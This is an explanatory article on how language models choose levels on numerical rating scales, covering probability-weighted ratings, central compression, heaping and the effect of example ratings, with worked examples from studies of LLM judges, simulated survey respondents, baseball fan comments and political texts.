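# How example ratings in a prompt change the scale levels a language model uses

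## How a language model gives a rating, and how to tell which levels it uses

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rate things on a numerical scale, and is then called a model rater. A researcher writes a prompt that describes the scale, adds the item (an essay, a word, another model's answer) and asks for a number. Researchers usually check a model rater by comparing its ratings with people's ratings of the same items. Often, people spread their ratings over the whole scale, while the model mostly uses a few levels and leaves others out. This is partly because many prompts contain example ratings, which are items shown with a rating, and the levels these examples cover can change the numbers the model gives.

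Language models now rate texts, company reports and especially the output of other models. Models that rate other models' output are called LLM judges (LLM stands for "large language model"). *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes safety audits in which one model, the auditor, tests another by playing the user and faking the results of tools. Two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and rated the auditor's side of the conversation from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of the 893 transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. When only one judge returned a score, the researchers used that score alone, so any peculiarity in how that judge uses the ten levels affected the result without being averaged with another rating.

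### Scales, labels and examples

The American psychologist Rensis Likert introduced his scale in 1932. Respondents read a statement and pick one of several ordered answers, such as five from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". Likert's scale was the sum over several such items. The term "Likert-type scale" is now commonly used more loosely for any short ordered scale of numbered or worded answers, even for a single item. Each possible answer is a rating level.

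The designer of a rating scale chooses how many levels it has. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models slant or censor their answers, had an LLM judge use scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 points. The 4-point scale has no middle level, so the judge cannot give a neutral answer. The levels of a scale are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal. On a scale of "poor", "average", "good" and "very good", only one level is below average. Anyone who averages ratings still treats the steps as equal.

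A prompt can explain a scale with level labels or example ratings. A level label describes a level in words, such as "5 = very concrete". An example rating shows an item at that level, such as the word "table" with a 5 beside it. A prompt with five labels and no example ratings is zero-shot, and adding one example rating makes it few-shot.

If the examples in a few-shot prompt are rated only 1 and 5, then 2, 3 and 4 are unshown levels. An unused level is one that the rater never or almost never gives, whether or not the prompt shows it. A model can give many 3s when no example is rated 3, and it can give no 1s even when an example is rated 1.

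### From probabilities to a rating

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. When a prompt ends by asking for a rating, most of the probability usually falls on the digits of the scale. Some researchers also limit the length of the output to get a single digit without commentary. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 responses from 0 to 3 under a limit of ten output tokens for this reason.

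Suppose that a model, asked for a rating from 1 to 5, assigns probability 0.1 to "3", 0.5 to "4" and 0.4 to "5". There are three ways to turn this into a rating:

- The likeliest rating is the level with the highest probability, here 4.
- A sampled rating is a random draw, here a 3 in one run out of ten, a 4 in five and a 5 in four.
- The probability-weighted rating is the average of the levels, each weighted by its probability. It is the sum over all levels k of k × p(k), here 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.3.

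*TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that using only the most likely rating loses information, because two items with different probabilities can have the same most likely rating. If a second item gets 0.4 on "3", 0.5 on "4" and 0.1 on "5", its most likely rating is also 4, but its weighted rating is 3.7.

The method used to read off a rating also determines which levels appear unused. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to levels 3, 4 and 5 for every item in a set, taking the most likely rating always gives 4, and level 5 appears unused. Sampling from the same probabilities gives a 5 about 40% of the time. The probability-weighted average is 4.3 for every item, which is not a level on the scale. A report that a model "never gives a 5" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the researchers used.

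*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether LLM judges favoured the same text in a pair as people had. Across four judges and several ways of posing the question, the weighted rating was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the gap. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored each text separately from 1 to 9, the most likely ratings of the two texts were equal in 35% of pairs on one benchmark. In 69% of those tied pairs, the weighted rating was higher for the text people had picked. For GPT-4o, 17% of pairs were tied, and the weighted rating was higher for the text people had picked in 72% of them.

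GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 20% of pairs on a 99-level scale, slightly more than on a 9-level scale. The ratings probably kept landing on the same few numbers, a pattern known as heaping. The four judges are old models by now, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) still found that scoring from the whole distribution usually works better than taking a single score. It also found that no single score range was best across judges and datasets.

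Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it gives a rating changes the probabilities of the ratings. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a short explanation before the score, the typical standard deviation of its probabilities shrank from about 0.8 of a level to about 0.3 on the 9-level scale. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which the score then follows. The weighted rating is then close to the most likely rating, so weighting makes less difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the weighted rating from 72.7% to 79.3%, but that of the most likely rating only from 69.6% to 72.2%.

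Even without written reasoning, the probabilities can be too concentrated on one level to be useful. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) describes a model that put nearly 100% on one answer when it rated news summaries from 1 to 5. The remedy was to set the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1, to 10. Flattening reveals faint preferences, which helps with ranking, but it can mislead anyone studying which levels a model uses. If a model puts 0.99 on "5" and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other four levels, its weighted rating is 4.98. Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 moves that rating to 3.28 through arithmetic alone.

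A milder version of the problem affects every weighted rating. The average can reach 5 only if the model puts all the probability on "5", so any uncertainty near the end of the scale moves the average toward the middle.

A researcher needs the token probabilities to compute a weighted rating. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scored companies' climate disclosures, got them from OpenAI's programming interface, which can return their logarithms. The weighted ratings separated the companies on a climate "A-List" from the rest better than the output token alone did.

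A level can have several tokens, for example "4" with and without a space before it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) handles this for yes-or-no verdicts by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" together. The same method works for five levels. The commercial interface in that study returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which is normally enough for a scale from 1 to 5 but too few for a scale from 1 to 100.

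When a model's rating probabilities are not available, repeated sampling can estimate them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had several judge models score each of 50 transcripts five times from 1 to 10 in *Bloom*, a tool for measuring how often a model shows a given behaviour. GPT-5's scores varied a good deal between runs, but the Claude models almost never changed theirs, and five runs of a judge that consistent give little more information than one.

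### What psychologists knew about human raters

People do not use scales evenly either. In a 1910 paper reprinted in *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913), Hollingworth described a "central tendency of judgment", in which people who judge a series of things shift each judgment toward the middle of the series. In one of his experiments, six students looked at a grey cardboard square for five seconds, waited five more, and then picked the one that seemed the same size from 30 numbered squares on a wall. The first series ran from 3 to 9 cm a side, and Hollingworth then added larger squares one at a time until it reached 40 cm. The students' average error on the 5 cm square was under 0.1 cm with the first series, but they overestimated its side by about 1.1 cm with the longest.

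They overestimated squares in general, but a general error does not explain why the error on one card grew as bigger cards joined the series. (The series always grew in the same direction, so some of the drift may have come simply from the order of the trials.)

Hollingworth's students were drawn to the middle of the range of things they saw, not the middle of an answer scale. Survey researchers use "central tendency" for a related habit, avoiding the end categories. Some respondents do this to avoid looking extreme or to leave room for stronger items later. Others choose mostly the ends, and the mix differs between countries. For model raters, the neutral term is "central compression", which means that the ratings lie closer to the middle of the scale than the reference ratings do, without implying a motive.

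People's judgments can also move toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. They had no good reason to move toward the wheel's number, because it carried no information about the answer. An example rating in a prompt is supposed to be informative, so a model that moves toward it may be doing what the prompt asks.

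Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, goes further and predicts the ratings themselves. It treats each rating as a compromise between two principles. Under the range principle, people divide the distance between the lowest and the highest item into equal stretches, one for each level. Under the frequency principle, they give each level to the same number of items. The rating J of an item is then

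J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

where R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items, F is its position in the rank order, both from 0 to 1, and w is a weight that experiments put at roughly 0.5.

Suppose a teacher marks eleven essays, and one of them is 40% of the way from the worst to the best but better than eight of the other ten. Then R is 0.4, F is 0.8 and J is 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 5, the essay gets 3.4, whereas range alone would give 2.6 and rank alone 4.2. The same essay would get a lower mark in a stronger class.

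A person who rates a hundred items soon learns their range, but a model that gets one item per prompt, with no examples, can get information about the range only from its training or the wording of the scale. Example ratings give it a small set of other items to compare with. If models behaved like Parducci's subjects, examples of the best and worst items would stretch the ratings toward both ends, and a surplus of poor examples would raise the ratings of middling items. This prediction is based on an analogy with people, and the way a model computes its next token doesn't guarantee it.

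### Measuring agreement and level use

A model can be an excellent rater by the usual standards and still never use some levels of the scale. Suppose people rate ten items 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, and a model rates the same items 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4. The model never gives a 1 or a 5, but each of its ratings is within one level of the human rating. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference, is 0.4. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of ratings follow a straight line, is 0.95 out of a possible 1. The Spearman correlation, which does the same with rank orders, is also 0.95.

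Correlation cannot detect compression because it ignores how steeply the model's ratings rise with the human ones. A better measure is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the model's ratings from the human ones. Here the slope is 0.6, so when the human rating rises by one level, the model's rises by 0.6 of a level on average. Without compression or error, the slope would be 1.

A low slope does not prove compression, however, because inaccuracy also lowers it. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the people's. For example, a second invented model rates the ten items 3, 1, 2, 2, 1, 5, 4, 4, 3, 5. It uses every level exactly twice, as the people do, but gives some levels to the wrong items, which lowers the slope without any compression.

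| Measure | Compressed ratings | Scattered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Levels never given | 1 and 5 | none |
| Identical to the human rating | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Within one level | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation (people: 1.41) | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Slope of model on human ratings | 0.6 | 0.6 |

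Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 minus the average squared difference between two raters' ratings divided by the average squared difference expected if each rater kept the same mix of levels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, large ones lower kappa far more than small ones, and a rater who stays near the middle makes few large errors. This is why the compressed ratings do better on kappa, as they also do on correlation and mean error. The slope is the same for both models. Only the standard deviation and the list of missing levels show which model has narrowed the scale.

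Published checks of model raters tend to rely on measures of agreement. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5's scores for 40 answers with manual labels of "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect". It reports a Pearson correlation of 0.72, a Spearman correlation of 0.75, a mean absolute error of 0.17, agreement within half a point in 87.5% of cases and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. Most such checks report less, but a judge that never gives the top score could do just as well on all five measures.

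Whether a missing level does harm depends on how the ratings are used. Compressed ratings can still rank items, losing only the difference between a 1 and a 2 and between a 4 and a 5. But they can fail completely when used to count items at or above a threshold. The people and the compressing model each rate four items 4 or higher, but the people give two items a 5 and the model gives none.

Evaluations of AI behaviour often count in this way. The main metric in Gupta and colleagues is the share of transcripts that the judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. On 40 transcripts, their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with human scores. Because of the threshold, the researchers cared more about agreement at the ends of the scale than overall. They therefore also grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found the most consistent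 agreement in the low and high groups. This check suits a threshold of 7, but it would not reveal a judge that gives 8s where people give 10s.

The simplest way to measure level use is to count how often each rater gives each level and compare the human and model counts. The human counts are essential because a model that gives no 5s to a set of mediocre essays may be right. The set also needs to be large enough, because a model that gives a certain level to one item in five, on average, still has an 11% chance of never giving it in a set of ten.

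## Survey answers: ratings asked for directly and ratings derived from words

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. The prompt describes a person, presents a product and asks how likely that person is to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the prompt contains no example ratings, the model may answer 3 for nearly every simulated person.

### Asking for a number

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) saw this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They had 57 surveys from a large maker of personal care products, in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a proposed product. For each respondent, the models received the slide describing the product and details such as the person's age, gender and income, and had to reply with a single digit.

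Both models mostly replied 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5. Most people had answered 4 or 5. The average rating across the products was 4.0 for people, 2.96 for GPT-4o and 3.17 for Gemini.

The researchers measured the fit with Kolmogorov–Smirnov similarity. For each level of the scale, this measure compares the shares of human and model answers at or below that level. The similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the two shares, so identical distributions score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.26 and Gemini 0.39. To see how low 0.26 is, suppose 25% of people answer 3 or less and a model always answers 3. The gap at level 3 is then 75 percentage points, and the similarity is 0.25.

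The occasional 2s and 4s still carried information. The models' average ratings of the 57 products correlated with the human averages at about 80% of the realistic maximum, which the researchers estimated by correlating one random half of the human respondents with the other. When they reworded the prompt to nudge the models toward the top of the scale, the distributions fitted slightly better but the ranking of the products got worse.

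When the prompt described the product in text instead of showing the slide, GPT-4o's average stayed at 2.96, but the standard deviation of the product averages rose from 0.11 to 0.45.

### The middle or the most popular answer

Simulated respondents often give narrower answers than people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measured this by the effective number of levels used, which is the exponential of the answers' entropy. An even split between two levels counts as two levels, while a 99-to-1 split counts as barely more than one. In four datasets, the simulated answers to a typical question effectively used between 0.49 and 0.85 times as many levels as the human answers. In one dataset, every simulated respondent gave the same answer on each of 28 further questions.

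Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also give a narrow range of answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked the models to answer 68 questions about work as those employees. On a typical question, gpt-5.4-mini's answers varied 0.28 times as much as people's. The researchers also had 31 of the models answer repeatedly as the same person. The median entropy of these repeated answers corresponds to effectively using about 1.4 scale levels, compared with 3.9 for the answers of the human population.

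The profiles were too weakly related to people's answers to justify much narrowing. A regression on the profile fields, which included age, education and position, predicted individual answers only 1% better than the frequencies of other people's answers did. A well-calibrated forecast for one employee would therefore be almost as wide as the whole population's distribution.

The answers do not always crowd at the midpoint. *SocioBench* (2025) compared four models with real respondents on questions about family and health. Where people favoured a few options, the models' answers were generally even more lopsided. Llama-3.3-70B's were the most lopsided, while Qwen3-32B's were spread more evenly. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) uses the term "central tendency bias" for crowding on the most common answer, wherever it lies on the scale. On a question about financial risk, this crowding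 was weaker when the description of the simulated person included real survey answers as well as demographic facts. On a question about compound interest, the simulated people mostly answered correctly and did not reproduce most of the errors that real people made.

In *Beyond Averages* (2026), simulated shoppers' answers reflected which combinations of brand and promotion were more attractive, but lacked most of the variation among people who saw the same combination. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found the opposite pattern in a small Llama model, which put many answers at both ends of the scale on several political questions where Americans more often chose the moderate option.

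Simulated respondents therefore do not always tend to choose the midpoint. The purchase surveys are a relatively clear case in which they did, because the models answered 3 even though the popular answers were 4 and 5.

### Asking for words first

Maier and colleagues suspected that the trouble lay in asking for a number. Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, works as follows:

1. The model answers the purchase question briefly in words.
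2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers (a vector), converts the answer into a vector.
3. It also converts five reference statements, one for each level, which run from "unlikely to buy" to "likely to buy".
4. The researcher computes the cosine similarity between the answer and each statement. This is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it is higher the closer the two texts are in meaning.
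5. The researcher subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides the results by their sum, which gives a probability for each level.

If s(r) is the similarity to the statement for level r, and s(min) is the lowest similarity, then

p(r) = (s(r) − s(min)) / Σ (s(k) − s(min)), summed over all levels k.

Suppose an answer has similarities of 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.39 to the statements for levels 1 to 5. Subtracting the lowest similarity, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09. Dividing these by their sum, which is also 0.30, gives probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and an average rating of 3.9.

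The subtraction is essential because sentences about buying something have similar embeddings even when they mean opposite things, so the raw similarities are close together. Without the subtraction, the same five numbers give probabilities between 0.17 and 0.23 and an average of 3.15. The method itself would then have crowded at least the averages around the middle of the scale. The subtraction also always gives one level a probability of zero. The researchers wrote six sets of statements and averaged the six resulting distributions.

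They also tried a simpler method, in which a new instance of the same model converted the written answer into a digit. Its prompt told it to act as an expert in Likert ratings and included examples of what kind of statement could lead to which rating.

| Method | Model | Average rating (people: 4.0) | Similarity to human distribution | Share of attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | GPT-4o | 2.96 | 0.26 | 82% |
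| Direct rating | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.17 | 0.39 | 80% |
| Words, then a digit from the same model | GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.72 | 85% |
| Words, then a digit from the same model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.33 | 0.59 | 92% |
| Words, then semantic similarity | GPT-4o | 3.77 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Words, then semantic similarity | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.51 | 0.80 | 91% |

### What made the ratings wider

Maier and colleagues conclude that narrow ratings result from how researchers ask, not from a limit of the models. The best evidence for this is that the second method also produced narrow ratings when its prompt had no examples. The model had already written its opinion down, so at least part of the narrowing must have arisen when it converted words into a number. The researchers give no figures for the version without examples. They also did not add examples to the direct prompt, so examples alone might have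 fixed most of the problem, without a written answer.

The good fit of semantic similarity rating is harder to interpret, because the method spreads each answer over several levels. If all 9,300 simulated consumers had written the same sentence, and its similarities had matched those in the worked example, the survey would have shown 10% 2s, 20% 3s, 40% 4s and 30% 5s. This would look like a realistic range of opinion even though every consumer had given the same answer.

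Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė show how large this effect can be. Besides the text generators, they tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each level instead of text. When they rounded the average from each set of probabilities to the nearest level, the answers of one model, Liquid d1, differed from the human distribution by 0.251 on a scale where 0 means identical. When they averaged the same probabilities over respondents instead, the difference was 0.037. All 14 models improved with the second method.

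Drawing one answer at random from each set of probabilities also brought the distributions closer to the human ones. But it made the pattern of correlations between questions less like the human pattern. For the model Jev 1.13, this similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.35. Much of the added variety was noise within each simulated person's answers rather than differences between people.

This cannot be the whole explanation for the purchase surveys, because the second method produces single whole numbers, with no spreading, and still raised GPT-4o's similarity from 0.26 to 0.72. A comparison of semantic similarity rating with the token probabilities behind the direct ratings would have been useful. Those probabilities were probably concentrated on "3", since increasing the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 raised GPT-4o's similarity only from 0.26 to 0.29.

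In another experiment, the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompt. Under their method, the distribution of simulated ratings became more like the human one (similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91), but the ratings became almost no guide to which products people preferred (the share of attainable correlation fell from 91% to 16%). Both could happen because the 57 human surveys all had averages close to 4.0 and were so alike that one fixed distribution would fit nearly all of them.

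Without the demographic details, Gemini's average rating of its own written answers also rose, from 3.33 to 4.25. Playing a particular person seems to have made the written opinions themselves more lukewarm, so converting words to ratings is only one reason for the missing 4s and 5s.

The opinions a model writes may also differ from those of the people it simulates. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, used semantic similarity rating in a test of three sunscreens with 94 Indian women. The models' reasons for or against buying sounded plausible but often repeated the product's selling points, including some that the real woman had rejected. In 30 difficult cases where a model had to predict the reasons directly, only 21% of the reasons it named matched the woman's own. To counter the pull toward moderate answers, Pandey and Jajoo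 had the model answer as a sceptic, as a balanced person and as an enthusiast, and averaged the results. This widens the spread of ratings, but the researcher has chosen the variety in advance.

### How much depends on the reference statements

Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys on which they report the results, so the 0.88 does not come from a test on new data. They also wrote new statements for one other question, how relevant the product was to the respondent, and Gemini reached a similarity of 0.81 on that question.

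Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, checked a variant of the method individually on 69 short survey answers written by a human. The answers covered eight topics, with every level from 1 to 5 represented in each. The variant gave exactly the expected rating for 65% of the answers and came within one level for 91%. Exact matches ranged from 3 out of 9 for answers about importance to 9 out of 10 for answers about satisfaction.

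Small changes to the reference statements had large effects. In a pilot with 17 texts, questionnaire-style statements ("I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor.") gave at best 9 exact matches, while everyday statements about being frustrated or delighted gave 14. Adding the survey question to each everyday statement reduced this to 11. On the full set of 69 texts, switching embedding models raised exact matches from 65% to 77%. The texts were the same within each comparison, so the level a text receives depends partly on the researcher's choice of statements and embedding model.

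These percentages are uncertain because a single researcher decided what rating each text deserved. The researcher marked 14 of the 69 texts in advance as cases where another reader might reasonably pick a neighbouring level. The differences between topics are also rough, because each topic had only eight to ten texts.

Vera Pichardo also asked models to rate the 69 texts directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 87% of the expected ratings and GPT-4o matched 83%, and neither was ever off by more than one level. Both did better than the similarity method. Both must also have used the ends of the scale, because at least 16 texts had an expected rating of 1 or 5, and a model that avoided those levels could have matched at most 53 of the 69, or 77%.

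GPT-4o rarely gave a 1 or a 5 as a simulated shopper, but it readily gave them to texts written to match those ratings. This fits poorly with the idea that models cannot turn words into extreme numbers. The texts probably explain much of the difference. A simulated shopper's mild remark about a body wash may belong near the middle of the scale, unlike a phrase such as "absolutely awful".

The similarity method can even pull ratings inward itself. Vera Pichardo had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers aimed at particular levels, and then had both methods rate them. The similarity ratings drifted toward the middle of the scale, while Haiku's direct ratings were almost right on average at the ends. (The "variance compression" that the paper reports for direct ratings is a different thing. It means that their errors varied about a quarter as much as the errors of the similarity method, not that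 the ratings crowded in the middle.)

### When the comment does not contain the rating

Vera Pichardo's test used texts that were each written to express a certain level, but real comments are less clear-cut. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used surveys in which five Major League Baseball teams asked fans to rate their day at the ballpark from 0 to 10 and then explain the rating. GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 of these explanations, without the ratings, and predicted each fan's rating. The prompt contained no examples.

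The prediction was exactly right for 36% of the fans and within one point for 67%. On average it was about one point too low. Adding the average error to each rating shows where the predictions went:

| Fan's rating | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

Hong and colleagues describe the predicted scale as compressed, but the predictions did not crowd around the midpoint of 5. For fans who gave a 5, the average prediction was 3.6, and GPT-4.1 predicted a 10 for 62% of the fans who gave one. It readily predicted top ratings for enthusiastic comments and predicted low ratings for mixed ones. Predictions for fans who gave a 0 did move toward the middle, but they could not go any lower, and uncertain predictions tend to move toward the middle for purely statistical reasons.

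The researchers' explanation is that fans rate the whole day but comment on whatever stood out, which is often something annoying. One fan gave a 10 and wrote that everything was great but the $40 parking was a rip-off. GPT-4.1 predicted a 5. The survey asked for the reason right after the fan chose the 10, so neither fading memory nor a change of setting can explain the mismatch. The researchers admit that they cannot fully separate this effect from distortions that arise when a model gives a number.

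*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) then tried to improve the predictions with a revised prompt, which told the model to look first for an overall verdict, then to weigh good points against bad ones, and not to penalize isolated complaints. This raised the share of predictions within one point from 67% to 69%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 reached 67% and GPT-4.1-mini 61%. The type of comment made a much larger difference. With GPT-4.1 and the revised prompt, the share was 86% for comments whose only emotional keywords were positive and 44% for those with only negative ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that prompts can correct some of the model's harshness, but that no prompt can recover how much a complaint mattered to a fan if the fan did not write that down.

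The argument is surely right about some comments. The sentence about parking, for example, doesn't show whether the rating was a 10 or an 8. But the experiments do not show how often comments lack this information. Comments with only positive keywords come mostly from fans who gave very high ratings, which are easy to predict within one point, so the gap between 86% and 44% reflects more than missing information. Nobody asked human readers to guess the ratings from the same comments, which would have given an idea of how accurately ratings can be predicted from the text.

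The studies also tested only two prompts, neither of which included example comments with the fans' ratings. Such examples could show the model that fans who complain about parking often give high ratings anyway, though not how a particular fan felt about parking. This could help because part of the error is consistent. When GPT-4.1 predicted a 6, the fans had given 7.4 on average.

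## Social science texts: scores that pile up on a few numbers

Political scientists often want to place texts on a continuous scale, for example by how fearful a comment is or how negative an advertisement is. A language model can score thousands of such texts cheaply, but its scores tend to cluster on a few numbers. These numbers differ between models and, unlike the 3s in the purchase surveys, need not be in the middle of the scale.

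Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, studied heaping with three sets of American political texts:

- 334 answers to an open survey question about immigration, scored for fear or worry
- 935 television ads from the 2008 Senate elections, scored for negativity toward the candidates they mention
- 3,499 statements from hearings of House committees, scored for grandstanding, which means taking positions rather than seeking facts

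In the zero-shot prompt for the immigration answers, the model was instructed to rate only fear, anxiety or worry, from 1 (none) to 9 (extreme), and to reply with just the rating. It was also told to ignore whether the writer disliked or blamed immigrants. The scale stops at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens.

The human reference contains no ratings. Online workers had read two texts at a time and picked the more fearful, negative or grandstanding one. Licht and colleagues turned about 54,000 of these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every text a score z such that

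P(text i wins against text j) = e^z(i) / (e^z(i) + e^z(j))

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A text that scores 1 higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the reference shows the order of the texts and how far apart they are, but not which ones deserve a 9. It can show that a model gives the same score to texts that people tell apart, but not that the model gives too many 8s.

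### Different heaps for the same texts

The human scores for the immigration answers formed two humps, symmetric around the middle of the scale. None of the models' ratings had this shape. The Qwen 2.5 models' ratings leaned toward the low end, especially the smallest model's, while the two Llama models' ratings formed two humps of unequal size. On the ads, Llama-3.3-70B gave most texts either a 1 or an 8.

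Licht and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the models agreed with each other. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the immigration answers, alpha was 0.78 between the two larger Qwen models but 0.08 between Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the hearing statements, it was 0.29 between the two Llama models. The models rated the same texts on the same scale with the same prompt, so at least some of the clustering on a few numbers must come from the models rather than the texts.

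### Weighting, comparing and fine-tuning

Licht and colleagues compared four ways of scoring a text. The simplest uses the model's most likely rating, and the second uses the probability-weighted rating. In the third, the model compares texts in pairs, as the online workers did, and the Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into scores. The fourth fine-tunes a small model (trains it further) on pairs that people have judged. The small model learns to score texts so that the difference between two scores predicts which text people picked. It outputs a continuous number rather than a digit token, so it can't favour particular digits.

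Weighting improved on the most likely rating in nearly every test with the ads and the hearing statements, but less consistently with the immigration answers. Licht and colleagues conclude that the most likely rating is the worst of the three prompting methods. The table compares the other methods. The first number in each cell is the Spearman correlation with the human scores. The second is the root mean squared error, a kind of average error that gives large errors extra weight. It is calculated after rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.25 equals two levels on the scale from 1 to 9.

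| Method | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Llama-3.3-70B, zero-shot | 0.74 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 0.19 | 0.54 / 0.19 |
| Weighted, Llama-3.3-70B, zero-shot | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.89 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.26 |
| Pairs, Qwen-2.5-72B, five examples | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Weighted, Qwen-2.5-72B, five examples | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
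| DeBERTa fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs | 0.83 / 0.23 | 0.88 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.21 |
| DeBERTa fine-tuned on all training pairs | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.19 | 0.78 / 0.16 |

Weighted ratings rank the texts at least as well as pairwise comparisons and need far fewer prompts. Rating the immigration answers takes 334 prompts, while comparing all 6,489 pairs that people had judged takes almost 26,000, because the researchers posed each comparison in four versions to cancel out any preference for the first text or for the label "1". Pairwise comparisons mostly have smaller errors, but this is partly because their scores are calculated with the same Bradley–Terry model as the reference scores.

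DeBERTa, which is far smaller than the prompted models, ranked the hearing statements better than any of them after training on 1,000 pairs. With all the training pairs (about 2,700 for immigration, 6,800 for the ads and 32,300 for the hearings), it also matched or nearly matched the best prompted model on the immigration and ad sets. Fine-tuning is a good choice for a researcher who already has human judgments, but these results offer little guidance on how to get a sensible spread of ratings from a prompt.

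Weighting sometimes fails to remove the heaps because the model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as Llama-3.3-70B typically did. If the most likely rating is 8, with a probability of 0.99, the weighted rating must fall between 7.93 and 8.01. With a probability of 0.6 on the 8, it could fall anywhere between 5.2 and 8.4. On the ads, Llama's weighted ratings ranked the texts almost as well as those of Qwen-2.5-72B did in a zero-shot prompt (0.89 against 0.91), but its error was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13). Even after weighting, and with five examples in the prompt, Llama's scores bunched near 1, 8 and 9.

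The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave the immigration answers about as many 6s as Llama-3.3-70B did, but with lower confidence, and weighting spread its ratings out much more. A stronger model can therefore benefit less from weighting.

Scores can pile up on a few numbers, or be compressed, and still show a high correlation. If a rater used only two levels but sorted the texts perfectly into an upper and a lower half, the scores would have a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the full ranking. Heaped scores may therefore be good enough for finding the most negative ads, but not for measuring how much more negative one ad is than another.

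For the three Qwen models and the smaller Llama, adding five randomly chosen example ratings to the prompt improved the ranking in 11 of 12 tests but increased the error in 7. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on the hearing statements, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.61 while the error grew from 0.16 to 0.39, or from about one level to about three. Five examples can cover at most five of the nine levels, and a random draw may well cover fewer. Licht and colleagues also tried choosing examples at fixed points along the scale, but this did not consistently help.

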